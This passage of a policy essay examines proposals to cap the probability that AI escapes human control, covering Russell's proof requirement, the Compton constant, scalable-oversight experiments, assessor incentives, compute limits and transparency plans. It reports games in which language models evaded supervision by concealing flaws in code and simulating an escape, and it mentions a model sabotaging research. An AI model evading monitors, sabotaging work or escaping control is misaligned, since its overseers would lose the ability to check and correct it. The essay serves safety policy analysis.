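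In practice, Russell's limit would probably ban any system that might escape human control. He says he is only asking for proof, not proposing a ban. According to him, companies reply that the rule is impossible because they don't know how to provide the proof. He thinks this reply implies that humanity has no right to protect itself from them. Reactor operators had to analyse their plants mathematically before running them, and he thinks AI companies should have to do the same.

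Russell's case for putting the burden of proof on developers does not depend on the exact limit. But a limit that every project fails gives a developer no reason to reduce its risk from 5% to 1%, since the project would be forbidden either way. The looser American proposal would reward that reduction, but it would also allow a risk that Russell considers outrageous.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence before they build it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, named this probability the Compton constant. The paper calls the story about Compton's limit apocryphal and gives the limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure that Pearl Buck probably wrote.

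The paper tests whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. In its experiments, language models played four games in which one model tried to evade oversight and another tried to stop it. The games involved hidden roles, a debate before a judge, concealed flaws in code, and a simulated escape from a company.

They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If a supervisor has a score of *E*<sub>G</sub> in a game and its opponent has *E*<sub>H</sub>, the supervisor's chance of winning is

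1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A supervisor 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11. The researchers then estimated how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, which they measured using scores from a public ranking of chatbots.

A chain of supervision might work better than a single step. A trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still. But every step must succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole chain has about a 51% chance (0.8<sup>3</sup>). The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game and calculated how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability.

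| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Hidden roles | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Concealed flaws in code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Even the result for debate is poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark found a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. That number probably comes from the two games in which supervision failed about 90% of the time. If so, it is not an estimate of the chance that AI will escape in the real world.

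Treating the failure rate as the probability of losing control assumes that the games resemble real supervision, that superintelligence will be 400 points stronger than the best model people trust, and that nothing else would stop an escape. The models in the games also misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. If only one superintelligent system in ten would try to escape, a 90% failure rate would mean a 9% chance of losing control.

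Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They present the work as a first step and expect their method to give a better estimate in more realistic tests. Their results are still a reason to doubt safety plans that rely entirely on AI supervisors.

They also point out that a risk run repeatedly adds up. If each attempt to supervise a new superintelligence has a chance *p* of ending in permanent loss of control, and one attempt happens in every period of length *τ*, people are as likely as not to have lost control after

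*τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*).

The control half-life is the time it takes for the cumulative probability of losing control of AI to reach 50%. With one attempt a year and a 1% risk each time, it is about 69 years. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, it is about 23 months. A government could lengthen it by making each attempt safer or by allowing fewer attempts.

### Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

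People who have studied the dangers of AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Whitworth reports estimates of 25% from Dario Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

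Some of this disagreement is about which outcome people mean. Axios notes that it may be extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of human control over society. Vermeer argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be hard for AI to cause human extinction. He could be right even if a severe loss of control is fairly likely.

People also estimate the risk over different periods, or don't state a period. Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10% within a decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is less than 0.1% a month for the whole world, about a thirtieth of what the American proposal would allow three companies at 1% a month each. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to fall within a few months, but assessors applying a monthly limit would have to guess which months.

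Averaging the estimates does not remove the disagreement. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The company breaks a 1% limit if judged by the mean (3.7%) but complies if judged by the median (1%). The choice of method could affect compliance more than anything the company does about safety.

A reduction in risk can be valuable even when it is too small to measure. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Assessors whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 could not tell whether a company had made such a cut.

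### Who would do the assessing

A company facing a limit on risk has a reason to persuade its assessors that its models are safe. The AI Futures Project expects this pressure and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could withstand it. It also worries that a president could push assessors to fail a company he disliked, and that nobody could easily prove their judgment was biased. Limits on computing power apply to every company equally, so favouritism would be easier to spot.

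Outside assessors have already had some of the access they would need. The group writes that the evaluation organisation METR has had nearly the same access as an employee at Anthropic, and that several companies have given it information for a report on their risks. But the report doesn't include the probabilities that a cap would require.

Assessors from rival countries would also have a reason to give false estimates. Suppose an American and a Chinese assessor review an American project under a 1% limit, and both privately put its risk at 1.5%. If the American reports 0.3% and the Chinese assessor honestly reports 1.5%, the average is 0.9% and the project passes. The Chinese assessor could respond by exaggerating, and soon neither estimate would be reliable. Using the median estimate from a larger panel would help, because one extreme answer could not move it far, but the two countries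 would have to agree on neutral members.

Assessments could also expose secrets, because an assessor who knows enough about a model to judge its risk may know enough to help a rival copy it. The group suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, since people can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. This would protect secrets better than human inspectors would, provided both governments trusted the auditing system. But if the auditing system were weaker than the model it examined, it could fail for the reasons that Engels and colleagues found.

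People who assess a risk may not be entitled to decide how much of it is acceptable. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes physicists who calculated an upper limit on the chance that an experiment would cause a catastrophe. They first described the result in reassuring terms, but later removed those descriptions and said they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. In a treaty, governments would have to make that decision. At a summit in New Delhi, Stuart Russell urged them to set an acceptable risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

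Assessors would still need a workable definition of the outcome. The AI Futures Project considers several thresholds for an irreversible takeover. A late threshold, such as a billion deaths, is clear, but governments might lose the power to intervene long before it is reached. An early one, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, gives more warning but is vaguer and could be harder to agree on.

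### No accident record to check against

Nuclear regulators can check their calculations against a long operating record, but no such record exists for permanent loss of control. To be 95% confident from experience that a company's risk was below 1% a month, assessors would need about 300 company-months without a disaster, which would take three companies more than eight years. Showing with the same confidence that a single project met Russell's limit would take about 300 million years. Even in eight years, the companies would replace their models many times, and assessors might learn little about the new models from the record of the old ones.

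A clean record is also weaker evidence than usual when the outcome is extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this differs from ordinary risk management only in degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew, had no large set of trials to draw on. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with contested expert estimates, and going ahead without any estimate is also a choice.

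This is a good reason for a government to take expert estimates seriously in its own decisions, but it is less helpful for accusing another government of breaking a treaty. NASA's managers could have postponed the launch without proving anything to a rival, but a country told to halt its most important technology will demand better evidence than a disputed average of expert estimates.

### Hidden projects

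A risk cap applies only to the projects that assessors know about. Suppose two countries limit their total risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, and every declared project complies. If there is a 1% chance that one of the countries is also running a secret project with a 5% yearly risk, that possibility adds 5 in 10,000 to the expected risk, five times the limit. To keep this added risk within the limit, inspectors would have to reduce the chance that such a project exists to 1 in 500.

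Kokotajlo's team is optimistic about finding hidden projects. In July 2026, Kokotajlo discussed the team's scenario of a US-China agreement, "AI 2040: Plan A", on a podcast. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The team thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with those run openly.

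That would make cheating less tempting, since a country would gain little from a secret project that was bound to lose. But a small secret team with stolen methods and no outside scrutiny might still build something it could not control, even if it were years behind the leaders, particularly if the open projects had stopped just short of a dangerous level.

A developer could also hide a secret project inside a declared data centre by reporting that its chips were serving customers while using some of them for training. Inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were, and the AI Futures Project thinks this would require monitoring devices that still need development. In the race model, the chance of catching a cheat had to be at least as high as the enmity between the two sides, so even a small gap in monitoring could undermine a cap between bitter rivals.

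### Sharing a total between countries

COSPAR gave each superpower a share of the total risk to Mars, but dividing a limit for AI would be much more contentious. The American proposal sets a limit for each company, so the total risk allowed depends on the number of companies. If China had six leading developers and the United States had three, a limit of 1% a month for each developer would give China twice the American allowance. Either government could also increase its allowance by licensing more companies.

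Giving each country an equal share of the risk would remove that incentive. But if the United States had more projects than China, it would have to make each one safer than a Chinese project, and would probably object. Dividing the risk according to computing power would favor the United States while it had more chips, so China might refuse.

Countries could trade their risk allowances, as companies in some places trade permits to emit carbon. Plan A includes a similar trade in computing power, which it uses to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Chips can be counted, but a permit to run a 1 in 100,000 risk would mean little if the buyer's and seller's experts disagreed about which projects needed one because their risk estimates differed by a factor of 100.

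Some risks would also be hard to assign to a country. If Chinese spies stole an American model and it escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai, the United States could blame China's poor containment and China could blame the American design. Most countries would have no leading AI project, so they would bear the risk without needing an allowance. In Whitworth's interview, Russell asked what right the people rushing AI development had to risk everyone's extinction without asking them, an objection that is not resolved by a formula dividing the risk between two governments.

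### Limits on computing power

Because risk is hard to measure, many proposals limit something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations as the proposed limit. MIRI chose a halt because it believes developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it.

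The draft would also require countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A country could therefore overlook many small clusters without missing an illegal training run, unless someone connected those clusters.

A rule like this avoids most arguments about probability. Inspectors would only need to agree on how many operations a model's developer had used, not on whether the model had a 1% or a 10% chance of escaping.

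A fixed limit on operations becomes weaker each year because the same number of operations can produce more ability. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match a run of about 10<sup>27</sup> today. MIRI proposes banning research that would make training more efficient and letting a technical body lower the limits. A research ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since researchers can develop many ideas with a small computer or none at all.

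Kokotajlo's team also objects that a complete halt would probably collapse within a few decades, as nuclear arms treaties have, and that the race would then resume, possibly in worse conditions. MIRI could reply that a few decades are worth having, especially if researchers used them to work out how to control superintelligence.

Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal published online, describes a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 1,000 times MIRI's limit. The US government would first ask its own companies to pause above that level, and would tell other countries that the pause might end if they refused to do the same. So a limit on computing power can depend on a rival's behaviour, just as a limit on risk can.

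The AI Futures Project describes two drawbacks of using such a proxy instead of capping risk directly. Letting companies spend only a fixed share of their computing power on developing AI slows progress most at lower levels of ability, although a delay would help most near superintelligence. The same limit would also apply to a company that has just caught its model sabotaging research and to one whose model behaves well, whereas a risk cap would probably force the first company to stop using its model.

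### Openness in place of a number

Plan A relies mainly on letting countries see each other's work. The United States and China would ban very rapid progress driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived in about 2040 instead of within a few years. Developers would have to publish what happens in their main training centres, including their models' designs, training methods and safety techniques, but customer conversations would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and others could object if they saw something dangerous.

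Openness would help with several problems that a risk cap faces. Assessors in both countries would have the same evidence, independent researchers could check their reasoning, and a company would find it harder to pressure all of them at once. Openness would also reduce the advantage of racing, because anyone who discovered a better method would have to share it. But it would not limit risk directly, since a country could still do something reckless openly.

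One objection is that publishing methods would also help secret projects. A country that hid 1% of the world's AI chips could use them to apply everyone else's best ideas. Plan A's defenders answer that the open projects would have far more computing power and that developers would not publish their trained models. The United States would also give up more than China because it has more secrets, unless Chinese companies are already stealing most of them.

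A long slowdown creates another danger, because countries would keep building data centres while it lasted. If the agreement collapsed, they could race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they signed. Plan A would therefore make new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its own in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, so that each could disable the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. This might deter a country from leaving the agreement, but it could also tempt one to strike early if it suspected the other of cheating.

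Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. His team thinks there is only a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Spread evenly over 12 years, a 15% risk is about 1.3% a year, more than a million times Russell's limit. Kokotajlo calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thinks every alternative is worse.

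### Does a limit make the risk below it acceptable?

Some critics would object to a cap even if governments could measure the risk perfectly, because a cap of 1% a month permits any risk up to that level. A careful company whose risk was 0.1% a month could increase it tenfold to catch up with its rivals, and tell the public it was within the legal limit.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related criticism that, because governments have not set safety goals for AI as they did for nuclear power, people promoting AI have been able to replace established risk tolerances with the logic of an arms race. This criticism seems to apply to a limit based on how much safety the United States can maintain while staying ahead of China. It does not apply to Russell's limit, which does not depend on who is ahead.

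One reply is that governments and companies already accept some level of risk, and leaving that level unstated doesn't lower it. A published number gives people something to oppose. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Voters might be horrified if a government announced a limit adding up to 40%.

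Officials who had enforced a 1% limit for a year without a disaster might also come to think of it as safe, even though any one company would have an 89% chance of getting through the year unharmed at that rate.

Britain requires nuclear operators to keep reducing risk until further reductions would take grossly disproportionate time, money or effort. A similar duty for AI companies would partly fix a weakness of a fixed cap, because a company whose risk was 0.1% could not relax its safeguards merely because the limit was 1%. But in a race, the main drawback of more safety work is delay, and a company or government that feared losing could claim that even another month of testing was disproportionate.
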